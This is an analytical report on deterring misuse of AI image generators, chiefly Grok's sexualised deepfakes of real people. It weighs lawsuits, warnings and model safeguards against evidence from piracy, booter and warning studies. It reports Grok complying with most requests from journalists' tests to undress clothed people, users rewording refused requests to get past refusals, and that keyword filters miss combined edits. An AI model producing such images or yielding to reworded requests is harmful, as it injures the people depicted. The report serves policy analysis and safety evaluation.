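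The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman considered when the law should make a third party responsible for stopping a wrongdoer. He used the term "gatekeeper" for someone who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve false financial statements, and an AI developer can refuse a request or close a user's account.

In a 1986 article, Kraakman argued that gatekeeper liability makes sense when practicable penalties on the wrongdoer can't deter serious misconduct and the gatekeeper doesn't have enough reason of its own to intervene. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for alternatives.

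Reputation gives developers some reason to stop misuse, but it may not be enough. Oregon alleges that xAI's "Spicy" mode, which turned images into sexualised video clips, was part of an effort to attract users. It is less clear whether a developer can reliably prevent misuse, because a refusal by Grok achieves little if another model will fulfil the same request. Under Kraakman's test, the less xAI's lawsuits deter users, the stronger the argument for making xAI responsible for stopping misuse.

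### Three users

An impulsive user may see a photograph and type a request within a minute or two. He probably hasn't heard of Harwood and may expect no consequences. Many such users are young and have little money, and American courts generally let minors back out of contracts. In a Pennsylvania case that Silverman describes, a high-school student allegedly used an AI app called Movely to make sexualised videos of five girls. The authorities charged him with harassment and offered him a diversion programme, which lets an offender avoid the usual prosecution. A million-dollar claim against someone like him would be close to worthless. If he acted on impulse, a refusal from the app might have been enough to stop him. The developer is a good gatekeeper in such cases, unless the user can just as easily find another app that will accept the request.

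A determined user plans ahead, uses false names and rephrases a request when the model refuses it. Harwood is an example if xAI's allegations are true. A user like this is more likely to think about getting caught, so a credible threat could affect him. If he wants child abuse images, he already risks prison, and a lawsuit would add little to that threat. A lawsuit could matter more if he makes sexual images of adults and has a house or a professional licence to lose. A refusal slows him down, but he may find a way around it or switch to a model on his own computer. One developer can't reliably stop him unless other developers block him too or the police arrest him.

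A foreign professional who sells harmful images or runs scams for a living is the most likely of these users to weigh gains against penalties, as Becker assumed. He may be wealthy but still judgment-proof in practice, because an American award is worth little until a court where he keeps his assets agrees to enforce it. Raising the award would therefore barely affect him, but making each operation less profitable would. The developer could be a strong gatekeeper here because it can cancel stolen keys and close many accounts together, which disrupts a business more than a hobby. But he can afford new accounts and will pay for them as long as the work remains profitable.

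### The best case for suing

Users could perceive the expected cost of a lawsuit as much higher than the table shows. People often judge a risk by the examples they remember, and they may remember news of one ordinary man facing a federal lawsuit longer than a count of suspended accounts. A public complaint also names the defendant, who may lose a job or a marriage before a court awards any damages. For a defendant who hasn't been arrested, those losses could be worse than the damages.

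The threat of a lawsuit needs at least some credibility to deter misuse. Paternoster and Iovanni discuss Harold Grasmick and George Bryjak's hypothesis that severe punishment deters people only when they think it reasonably likely. If the hypothesis is right, a developer would need to sue often enough that users didn't see each case as a freak event. It could also directly warn the people most at risk of being sued. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police met members of violent gangs and warned them that any serious violence would bring every available penalty on the whole group. Early accounts of similar programmes in other cities reported dramatic results, but later evaluations found more modest effects. A developer could try something similar by telling a user, straight after refusing a request, that it had logged the attempt and had sued people for the same thing.

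The effect of publicity alone is hard to evaluate. According to Oregon's complaint, xAI and X Corp. together sent NCMEC 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, when Musk issued his warning. The increase doesn't show that the warning failed, because the January total may include old reports that xAI resubmitted, and image generation on X had only recently opened to all users.

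Lawsuits can also help a developer identify anonymous defendants, because a court can order internet providers, email services and payment companies to hand over identifying records in a process called discovery. This raises the chance of getting caught, which Nagin found matters most for deterrence. Discovery is especially useful against a group, because one member's records may lead to others. Microsoft's suit against the Storm-2139 group is a better model for this than Harwood's case.

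A court order can work even if nobody is afraid of it, as when Microsoft seized the group's website. In Becker's model, a seizure lowers the benefit of misuse instead of raising the expected punishment, so it can affect a foreign professional who would ignore an award of damages. The group can build another site, but it has to pay for it and win back its customers. A seizure is much less useful against someone working alone, who may have nothing to seize except an account that the developer could have closed without going to court.

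## What happened when internet users were sued or warned

xAI has been suing users over images only since July 2026, which is too recent to say much about the effect. Older campaigns against internet users went on for longer, and researchers counted what people did afterwards. Some of those people faced real lawsuits or arrests, while others only saw a message on a screen.

### The record industry's lawsuits

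The largest campaign of lawsuits against ordinary internet users began in the United States in 2003. Millions of people were copying music with peer-to-peer programs such as Kazaa, which let users download files from each other's computers. In June the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, announced that it would sue individuals who shared songs, and in September it filed the first 261 suits. It ended the campaign in 2008, after taking legal action against about 35,000 people. Most settled for a few thousand dollars.

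The announcement alone may have had some effect. In the week ending July 6, 2003, the file-sharing program Morpheus had 15% fewer visitors than in the week before, and its rival iMesh had 16% fewer, according to Internet News' *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat*. But a week is a short period, and this one included Independence Day, when many Americans were probably away from their computers.

Sudip Bhattacharjee and his co-authors tracked more than 2,000 file-sharers through the music industry's threats and early suits. The legal action had a much greater effect on people who shared many files than on those who shared few, according to the summary of the results in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014). This fits the industry's stated plan to start with the heaviest sharers. Even so, a substantial amount of pirated music remained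 available. Copying may also have fallen less than sharing, because users could avoid a suit by switching off sharing and still download from others.

It is less clear how long the effect lasted. In telephone surveys by the Pew Internet Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. By February 2004 it had risen to 18%, although the industry was still suing people. *Lesson Spurned?* (Bachmann, 2007) later used Pew's data to study how file-sharers had reacted to the suits. However, people who had just read about the lawsuits may not have admitted to an interviewer that they downloaded music. Some of the drop may therefore have come from less honest answers, and some of the recovery from people becoming less afraid to admit it.

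File-sharing continued despite the RIAA's legal campaign, which was far bigger than anything an AI developer has tried. The RIAA took legal action against more than 10,000 people for each person xAI is known to have sued over images.

### Sweden's enforcement law

In April 2009, a new Swedish law implementing the European Union directive IPRED let copyright holders ask a court to make an internet provider reveal who was using a particular IP address. The law mainly raised file-sharers' chance of getting caught, without changing whether file-sharing was legal. Research on deterrence finds that the chance of getting caught matters more than any other aspect of punishment.

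*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compares Sweden with Norway and Finland. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the neighbouring countries from the change in Sweden over the same months. This removes the effect of anything that affected all three countries, such as a growing taste for online video. The paper estimates that the law reduced Swedish internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% during its first six months.

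Traffic is only a rough measure of piracy, because it includes everything else people do online. But a 16% fall in total traffic implies a larger percentage fall in file-sharing. If file-sharing made up half of Swedish traffic, for instance, it would have had to fall by about a third. An earlier version of the study, Adermon and Liang's *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), put the fall in traffic at 18%. It found no significant effect on cinema ticket or DVD sales, so the people who stopped pirating films don't seem to have started paying for them.

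After six months the effects had almost disappeared, which Adermon and Liang thought was probably due to weak enforcement. Swedes seem to have reacted to the risk they imagined until they saw what the risk actually was. If so, a new threat can deter people for a while even if nobody carries it out, but the effect wears off as they notice that nothing has happened to anyone they know.

### France's warnings

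France tried a more gradual approach. Under a 2009 law known as Hadopi, after the agency that enforced it, internet subscribers caught sharing files illegally first got an email. A second offence brought a registered letter. After a third within a year, the agency could refer the case to a court, which could suspend the subscriber's internet access for up to a month.

*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with sales in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. It used weekly figures from the four major record labels for July 2008 to May 2011. French sales followed those of the other countries closely until March 2009 and then moved ahead. French sales were about 22.5% higher for songs and 25% higher for albums than the researchers would have expected without France's graduated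 response law.

Sales began to rise while the French parliament was still debating the law, which is odd because the law was supposed to work through penalties. It took effect in October 2009, and the agency sent no warnings until September 2010. By the end of the study, nobody had received a third warning or a penalty. Danaher and colleagues suggest that people changed their behaviour when they heard about the law, noting that Google searches for its name in France first peaked in March 2009. People may have been confused about whether it was already in force.

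The news site TorrentFreak (2012) objected that French sales had risen more sharply before the law than in the two years after it. Danaher and colleagues had tested for an earlier difference and found no statistically significant one, but with only one country under the law, it's hard to rule out some other cause specific to France. They also found that sales rose by 30% in rap and hip hop, which people pirated heavily, and by only 7% in a group that included classical and jazz. One would expect this pattern if the law were responsible, but neither estimate was statistically significant on the researchers' own cautious test, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

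The IFPI, the international record industry body, paid Brett Danaher for presenting the results to it and writing a non-technical version. The payment is a reason to read the study carefully, though the researchers disclosed it and say they worked independently. Danaher, Smith and Telang later wrote that they had "watched with concern" as others interpreted their findings in ways they hadn't intended.

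Arnold and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion from a survey that asked French internet users whether they pirated music or films, how much they pirated and how likely they thought they were to get caught. People who thought they were likely to get caught were no less likely to pirate, and those of them who did pirate didn't pirate less. People with many pirates among their friends tended to use direct downloads and other channels that the agency didn't monitor, since the law covered only peer-to-peer networks.

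The researchers had expected part of this result because of how the law worked. In their model, a person decides whether to use a monitored network when the first detection brings only a warning. Suppose he intends to stop once he gets one. The value of starting is

V = uₙ/r + (u − uₙ)/(r + kP)

where u is what he gets each year from using the network along with everything else, uₙ is what he would get from everything else alone, r is the rate at which he discounts the future, and kP is the yearly risk of detection as he sees it. The first term, uₙ/r, is the value of never using the network at all. The second is the extra benefit he enjoys until the warning arrives.

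A higher risk makes the second term smaller but never negative. If the extra benefit is worth €100 a year and he discounts the future at 5%, starting is worth about €667 at a detection risk of 10% a year and still €100 at a risk of 95%. So as long as the first warning carries no penalty, he has no reason not to start. The model predicted that a higher risk would make people pirate less once they had started, but the survey showed no such effect.

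In a survey like this, piracy may affect people's beliefs about the risk as much as those beliefs affect piracy, because people who pirate a lot may know more about how rarely anyone gets caught, or may already have had a warning. Respondents may also lie. But their beliefs can't have been based on many prosecutions. The agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings and about 250,000 second warnings, and by December 2013 only 54 cases had led to legal action, or about one for every 44,000 first warnings.

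The two French studies conflict less than they appear to, because Danaher and colleagues measured legal sales, while Arnold and colleagues measured piracy and people's beliefs about the risk. Arnold and colleagues attribute the rise in sales to the public debate and the government's education campaign, which they say drew listeners' attention to legal shops. If they are right, the law changed behaviour mainly through publicity, and the warnings and penalties added little.

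### Police action against attacks for hire

Most people who share music consider it a minor offence. Police have also tried to reduce a more serious offence, the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month. Their customers include teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game, and many wrongly believe that using a booter is legal.

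In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how the number of attacks changed after police acted. Their main data came from decoy machines that looked useful to attackers and recorded attempts to use them. For the period from June 2016 to April 2019, a statistical model predicted the number of attacks each week from the long-term trend and the time of year. The researchers found five periods when attacks were well below the prediction.

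| Event | Date | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the vDOS booter | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, and arrest its alleged operators | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network, and other events | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
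| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The longest fall in attacks came after HackForums closed the section where customers compared booters and found new ones. Nobody was arrested, but the forum's owner had spoken to an FBI agent by phone before the closure. The FBI's operation in December 2018 also made booters harder to find, by taking seven offline at once. Closing Webstresser, a large booter, had a much shorter effect because its customers went elsewhere. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the action against Webstresser, attacks more than doubled, apparently in revenge.

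The falls after sentencings are harder to interpret. The 40% fall in October 2018 is the largest in the table, but other events were disrupting the market at the time. After a British court imposed the vDOS sentence, attacks on Britain fell by 20%, but attacks on the United States did not change significantly. Collier and colleagues concluded that publicity about court cases had no consistent effect.

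Their method also makes it easy to find an apparent cause for any drop, because they began with the unexplained drops and then linked them to events in the news. There were so many arrests and court hearings in those years that one was likely to have happened near any given drop. They are themselves cautious about cause and effect.

The results provide little evidence on the effect of punishing customers, who are the closest equivalent to the users of an AI model. In December 2016, police in several countries acted against booter customers, making 34 arrests and interviewing 101 suspects. But this happened in the middle of the 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter section, so the effect of the police action can't be separated from the effect of the closure.

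Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper measure aimed at customers of booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling young people in Britain who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets, which had grown throughout 2017, stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began to rise again a couple of months after the campaign ended.

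Booter customers told each other that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal, and the advertisements contradicted this just as new customers were looking for a service. Collier and colleagues think this is why the advertisements worked, rather than because they made people weigh up the risk of punishment. It would explain why the number of attacks levelled off but didn't fall, since existing customers probably carried on. When police in other European countries later tried similar advertisements, the effects were mixed and short-lived.

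Police then repeated the mass takedown on a larger scale, closing 48 booters in December 2022 and 11 in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied both rounds in *Assessing the Aftermath*, combining four sets of attack records with data on visits to the seized websites, which had started to display a police notice.

The first round of police seizures reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most. Some of that drop may have been seasonal, since attacks often fall around Christmas, and two of the four data sets also showed a significant drop the year before, when police had seized nothing. The second round had no significant effect. Of the 48 booters that police closed in the first round, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second round returned, typically within two days.

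The booters that came back got 80% to 90% fewer visits than before. Yet the number of attacks recovered, so customers must have found other services or other ways to attack. At least a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them, which suggests many already knew where else to go.

Vu and colleagues also read posts on HackForums and found that users were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier, and that few still claimed booters were legal. The police had changed how this community saw the risk, but the worldwide number of attacks returned to normal within weeks. The people who discuss arrest on a forum may not be the ones who order most of the attacks.

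The British police had also set up fake booters, which let visitors register and then told them that the police ran the site. These sites drew 7,001 visits in two months, but interest faded after about a week. Customers could have been easy to trace, since only about 2% of visits to the seized and fake sites came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the user's address. The police mostly chose to warn customers because they believed many were minors.

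### Warnings to people looking for illegal images

The researchers in these studies could not choose at random who faced the threat. Criminologists have randomly assigned who sees a warning message, including in experiments on people looking for sexual material that is illegal or close to it.

For *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues set up a website that falsely claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, in which the performers are supposedly just over 18. They randomly assigned the 419 people who tried to visit it to five groups. One group went straight to the entry page. Each of the other four groups first saw a different warning, which said that the material could harm viewers, that it could harm victims, that police could trace visitors, or that the material might be illegal.

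Without a warning, 27% of visitors turned back, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one, depending on the message. The two messages about police tracing and illegality worked best, which is some evidence that people were reacting to legal risk and not just to an interruption. But about half of the people who saw those messages still tried to enter.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department programme that reviews research on crime prevention, rates such warnings "Effective", its highest category. The rating also covers an experiment on people trying to upload sexual photographs of women. Those who saw a warning were again significantly less likely to continue. This experiment is probably the closest to NCII, because the warning is meant to protect an adult and the user already has a picture of her.

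These experiments show that a message can stop someone once, but not whether that person went to another website a minute later, or what would happen if they saw the same message every week.

Warnings have done less to stop computer intruders. The criminologist David Maimon and his colleagues set up computers for hackers to break into, 86 in one experiment and 502 in another. Some of the computers displayed a warning banner once an intruder was inside. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), they report that intruders who saw the banner didn't leave at once and broke in just as often, but stayed for less time. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when an offender carries on but limits the offence to reduce the risk.

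The banner's effect on repeated intrusions was weaker on computers with a fast internet connection, which are more useful to hackers. In a later experiment, summarised by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the banner did not significantly affect whether intruders looked around the system or changed file permissions. People who have already broken into a computer have presumably accepted some legal risk, so they may learn little from a reminder of it.

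### The Pornhub warning and chatbot

The largest test of warnings took place on the pornography website Pornhub. From February 2021 it showed British users a warning when their search terms suggested they were looking for CSAM. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot developed by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity. The chatbot told users that such material was illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline for people worried about their sexual thoughts or behaviour.

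*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) compared the share of searches that triggered the warning in three successive Julys. The share was 0.101% in 2021, when users saw only the warning, 0.080% in 2022, when the chatbot was also running, and 0.088% in 2023, when the operators switched the chatbot off for about four weeks.

The rise after the chatbot was turned off supports the idea that the chatbot had an effect. But the operators had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before, and flagged searches had been declining over the whole project. Their share in July 2023 was still 13% lower than two years earlier, although users saw no chatbot in either month, so something else must explain a good part of the decline. The warning may be the reason, but nobody can tell, because the researchers had no data from before it appeared.

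The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation* says that the chatbot "has led to a decrease" in searches for abuse material. The figures show that searches fell, but they support only the weaker claim that the chatbot may have contributed.

The researchers also looked at what people did after a warning. About 82% of the sessions with any warning had only one, and the researchers label these "desist". That label is generous, because a session covers one browser on one device, usually for less than a day, so a person who tried again on his phone would count as a new session. Somebody who gave up on Pornhub and searched another site would also appear to have stopped, as the researchers acknowledge. Some people may have typed an ambiguous term and never wanted abuse material.

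Pornhub withheld the search results when it showed the warning, so the evaluation doesn't show whether people stopped because they were afraid or because the search didn't work.

Very few people accepted the offer of help. The site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times, and 1,656 users asked for more information. The helpline identified 68 calls and chats that seemed to result from the project, though it probably missed others. Some callers were panicking after a single warning and feared that they were on a watch list or would go to jail. Others called to ask how to get rid of the message. Requests for help fell over the months, perhaps because many users had already seen the message.

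### Real sanctions and randomised messages

In the piracy and DDoS studies, people faced lawsuits, arrests or the loss of a service, and researchers could follow the results for months, but they had to guess what would have happened otherwise. In the experiments, researchers randomly chose who saw a warning, so the groups should have been alike in everything else. However, nobody was punished, and the researchers usually measured only one decision.

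| Case | What users faced | Compared with | What the study could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIAA suits | Lawsuits | The same people earlier | Downloading without sharing |
| Swedish law | Easier identification | Norway and Finland | Other reasons for changes in traffic |
| French law | Publicity, then warnings | Five countries, or other users in a survey | Other French events; dishonest answers |
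| Booter seizures | Loss of the service, some arrests | The predicted trend | Chance and seasonal falls |
| "Barely legal" website | A message | Randomly chosen visitors without one | What people did next |
| Pornhub | A message and a refusal | Other periods on the same site | Searches on other sites |

Across these studies, users reacted to a new threat, often quickly, but in most of the cases that researchers followed for long enough, the effect faded within weeks or months. The main exception is French music sales, which stayed higher for two years, though Arnold and colleagues doubt that fear was the reason. The experiments may look more successful partly because researchers stopped measuring so soon. The Swedish law, for example, would have looked like a lasting success if the study of it had ended after six months.

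### Applying the results to AI misuse

Anyone on the same network could see which files a file-sharer offered, whereas often only the developer can see a request to a chatbot. That makes it harder for victims and the police to discover misuse, but a developer that keeps logs can detect far more of it than the record industry could of file-sharing. The developer could also tell a particular user exactly what he had done, while the RIAA had to rely mostly on the news to reach file-sharers. A developer can do neither when the model runs on a home computer.

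The Swedish and French results probably overstate how much a threat could deter NCII, because music fans who were afraid to pirate a song could buy it for about a euro. NCII has no comparable legal substitute. The booter market is a closer match in this respect, and the number of attacks there recovered within weeks.

The British advertisements suggest that warnings work best on people who don't realise they are doing something wrong. This could matter for NCII of adults, because a teenager may see an undressing app as a joke and the law is new in many places. It is much less relevant to CSAM, since few adults can believe that it is legal. Still, some visitors to Pornhub reacted with fear, and the experiments with "barely legal" pornography suggest that people who haven't yet committed themselves can be deterred. Determined users are more like Maimon's intruders, who carried on after the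 warning.

Gradual penalties are less useful the more serious the misuse is. A developer that sends a warning for the first violation and closes the account after the third lets every user break the rules twice before losing access, much as the French law did. This is reasonable for spam or rude jokes. But the first successful attempt to generate a sexual image of a child is already a serious crime, and a warning afterwards comes too late to protect the child in the picture.

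Even a temporary effect can be worth having. The ten-week drop of a third in DDoS attacks spared thousands of people, and if a lawsuit reduced NCII requests for a month, some people would never appear in such a picture. But the developer would have to keep finding new ways to get users' attention, because repeating the same action may achieve much less, as the second round of booter seizures shows.

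Legal action can also target businesses that sell misuse, as when Microsoft seized the Storm-2139 group's website. That seizure resembled the action against booters, and the booter studies suggest that such a group could be back online within a day or two, but with far fewer customers. Closing the place on HackForums where customers found booters had a longer effect than closing any single booter, which supports targeting the advertisements and app listings through which people find nudify apps. Cutting off payments may help too. When PayPal stopped serving the vDOS booter, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite.

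AI developers could answer much of this with an experiment that neither the RIAA nor the police could run. A developer could refuse every prohibited request as usual, then warn a random half of the users who made them that they could be sued. Nobody would lose any protection, since both groups would get the same refusal and the company would still report apparent CSAM. If the warned users made fewer prohibited requests than the rest over the next six months, the threat would have deterred requests that refusal alone did not. The warned users might instead have moved to another company's model, and several developers would have to compare their records to find out.

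## How model-level safeguards compare

Outsiders can measure the effect of a safeguard more easily than the effect of threatening users with a ban or lawsuit, because a tester can send a chatbot a hundred forbidden requests and count the refusals. The evidence on safeguards is therefore better, although most of the evidence on image safeguards concerns Grok.

### Where safeguards act

A developer can start by filtering the training data, the text or images from which a model learns. A model trained without pornography is worse at producing it. According to Michigan Public, Stability AI said in 2022 that it had filtered sexual material out of the data for version 2 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Users complained of censorship, and version 2 was much less popular than the versions before and after it.

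The developer trains the model to refuse at a later stage, by giving it examples of requests it should decline and rewarding it for declining similar ones. The model can then take context into account, but it learns a tendency rather than a fixed rule. It may therefore accept a reworded version of a request it has refused, as xAI alleges Grok did for Harwood.

Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model. A request filter checks the user's words and any uploaded picture before the model starts work. An output classifier checks the finished text or image before the user gets it, so it can catch a harmful result of an innocent-sounding request. Most classifiers give each item a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A stricter setting stops more misuse but also more legitimate work. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its filters include lists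 of the digital fingerprints of known abuse images and classifiers that look for key words such as "child" (*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026).

Keyword filters are a weak defence against abusive image editing. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied about 1,500 conversations in which Grok made an intimate image of a real person. Three-quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of edit, many of which would look harmless on their own. The researchers recommend checking the original photograph, the request and the result together before anything is posted.

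A developer can also restrict a feature, for example by disabling edits to photographs of real people or limiting them to subscribers. This is crude, but users can't get around a disabled feature by rewording their prompts.

### Grok's restrictions in 2026

People can use Grok through its public account on X, a private chat inside X, or a separate app and website. xAI didn't restrict all of these at once, and the companies later gave different dates for the restrictions to the Canadian regulator and to a Dutch court.

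| Date in 2026 | Restriction, by the companies' account | What others found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| About January 4 | Stronger filters against sexual images of children | A Dutch judge still doubted their effectiveness in March |
| January 8 | Grok's X account makes images only for subscribers, and blocks sexualised images of real people | Far fewer images; a much smaller share showed people in minimal attire |
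| January 14 | The block on sexualised images of real people extends to all versions of Grok | Journalists still got such images from the app and website |
| January 20 | The date given to the Dutch court for worldwide limits on images of real people | Grok complied with 29 of 43 test requests a week later |
| By June | Non-subscribers lose the main image generator in the app and on the website | Sexualised images of famous women still on Grok's website |

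The subscription limit alone probably prevented most of the images that Grok's account would have made on X. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), verified users made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate and few others subscribed, the total fell by nearly four-fifths, including harmless images. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half around New Year to less than 10% on January 13 and 14. Together, these figures suggest the account was then making about two such images for every 50 it had made before.

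That estimate is rough, and some of the fall might have happened anyway as the craze passed or as governments threatened X. But Conger and colleagues found that after January 14, Grok's account largely ignored requests for the most common kind of edit, though it still produced slightly less revealing versions. People were still making these requests, so users hadn't simply lost interest or been scared off by Musk's warning.

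Most of the measured fall came before X announced its technical limits on January 14 (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*), when AI Forensics was finishing its count. This timing fits xAI's later statement to the Canadian regulator that it had begun blocking these images on Grok's X account on January 8.

The subscription limit did not cover the separate app, which still let people make pictures without paying on January 9, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026) that "a month's subscription is not a robust solution". Still, the companies told the Dutch court that the limit had ended anonymous image generation through Grok's X account.

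xAI says it extended its block to the app and website on January 14. A day later, Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge reported that both were still producing photorealistic nude images of real people, according to Futurism (2026). The Guardian then managed to turn photographs of clothed women into short undressing videos and post them on X without any sign of moderation.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a more systematic test by Reuters. Nine reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not consented. Between January 14 and 16, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it the pictures would be used to degrade someone. On January 27 and 28, it complied with 29 of 43 requests.

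The compliance rate thus fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the difference could easily be due to chance. The second result is also hard to reconcile with a later letter in the Dutch case, in which the companies' lawyers wrote that "stringent technical safeguards" had covered Grok worldwide since at least January 20. When Grok did not comply, it rarely seemed to be refusing because of what was asked. It described a request as inappropriate only seven times, and otherwise often gave an error message, no reply or a picture of somebody else.

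Fontana and colleagues provide the best later figures for Grok's X account. Between February 19 and March 27, they collected about two million public conversations, including 50,041 in which Grok made an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model searched these for intimate images of real people, and a human reviewer checked everything it flagged. The reviewer confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3.05%. The rate falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users said the picture was of themselves.

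The difference between this 3% and AI Forensics' earlier figure of about half doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards, because AI Forensics counted anybody in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues counted only images that a user had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise. They have no figures from before the restrictions. They also left out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, some perhaps because X had removed them. If all of those had been violations, the rate would have been nearly 6%. The sample contains only conversations in which Grok made a picture, so it can't show how many requests Grok refused.

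In March, X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It didn't give a baseline, and xAI supplied no figures for the app and website. The commissioner concluded in June that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked, and recommended suspending the image generator until they could. The companies declined to suspend it but agreed to annual outside audits.

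WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women on Grok's website that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. But researchers who spoke to WIRED thought the filters had reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the filters. These complaints are anecdotal, but the users would have little reason to complain if the filters didn't stop them.

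### The Dutch order

A court can also order a developer to prevent its model from producing certain outputs. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in February, using a fast procedure for urgent cases. On March 26 the judge granted its claims almost in full.

A judgment by the Amsterdam district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026) forbids xAI to generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also forbids xAI to make, distribute or possess in the Netherlands anything that is child pornography under Dutch law. The two X companies may not offer Grok on X while it breaks the first ban, and the Irish company that runs X in Europe also may not offer it while it breaks the second. All three companies must explain in writing how they have complied.

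Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million. The judgment sets this limit separately for each company, for a total of €30 million, although Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, gives €10 million as the overall limit. A company that did nothing would reach its limit after 100 days and face no further daily penalties.

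The companies said that their safeguards made abuse images of children impossible to generate, but also that no technical measure could guarantee full compliance, a contradiction the judge noticed. Offlimits had made a sexualised video from a real person's photograph on March 9, the day it met the companies' lawyers to discuss the case. The companies replied that Grok had refused when they repeated the requests. They also admitted that they hadn't tested requests mentioning the ages of minors, because doing so is illegal. The law makes this kind of safeguard harder to check, but without those tests the companies had little basis for their confidence.

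The companies also argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge held that this did not rule out an order, because xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images.

Offlimits (2026) says that the ban applies worldwide in practice because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. The judge didn't say this. A company that can't recognise Dutch residents may have to block everyone to be sure of complying, but it could also choose to risk violating the ban.

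There is little public evidence on whether the companies have complied, and no penalty payment had been reported by early December. Fontana and colleagues stopped collecting data the day after the judgment. In June, WIRED found that Grok's website still hosted sexualised images of real women, but the images would breach the first ban only if those women lived in the Netherlands. The European Union has since banned AI nudification tools outright, and the European Commission's investigation of Grok, which began in January, is still open. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that new rules will achieve much if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

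### The same request to several chatbots

Other companies' chatbots did much better than Grok when journalists gave them similar requests.

| Test | Grok | ChatGPT | Gemini | Meta's AI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, January 2026 | Complied with 74 of 98 requests | Refused all | Refused all | Refused all | Not tested |
| WIRED, June 2026 | Source of the images in question | Refused | Refused one request, complied with another | Refused | Refused |
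| NPR, July 2026 | Error message from the free version | Refused | Refused | Not tested | Not tested |

These tests show that a general-purpose chatbot can refuse plain requests of this kind and still be popular. They weren't designed to measure low failure rates. Reuters didn't say how many requests it sent to each rival, but even 98 refusals out of 98 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%, which could still mean a great many images on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The reporters also made no serious attempt to get around the safeguards, so the results apply more to impulsive users than to determined ones.

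Rival companies haven't always been so strict. NPR reported, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that Google and OpenAI also updated their image tools in 2025 to let users strip people down to swimwear. Companies have to maintain safeguards for them to keep working, and test again with each new feature. Before the scandal, xAI rated the risk that Grok would periodically generate sexualised deepfakes as "low" in its privacy assessment.

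### Classifiers for text models

Researchers have measured classifiers for text much more thoroughly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote rules about what to allow and forbid, and used a language model to generate many examples from them. They then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check Claude's answers as it wrote them.

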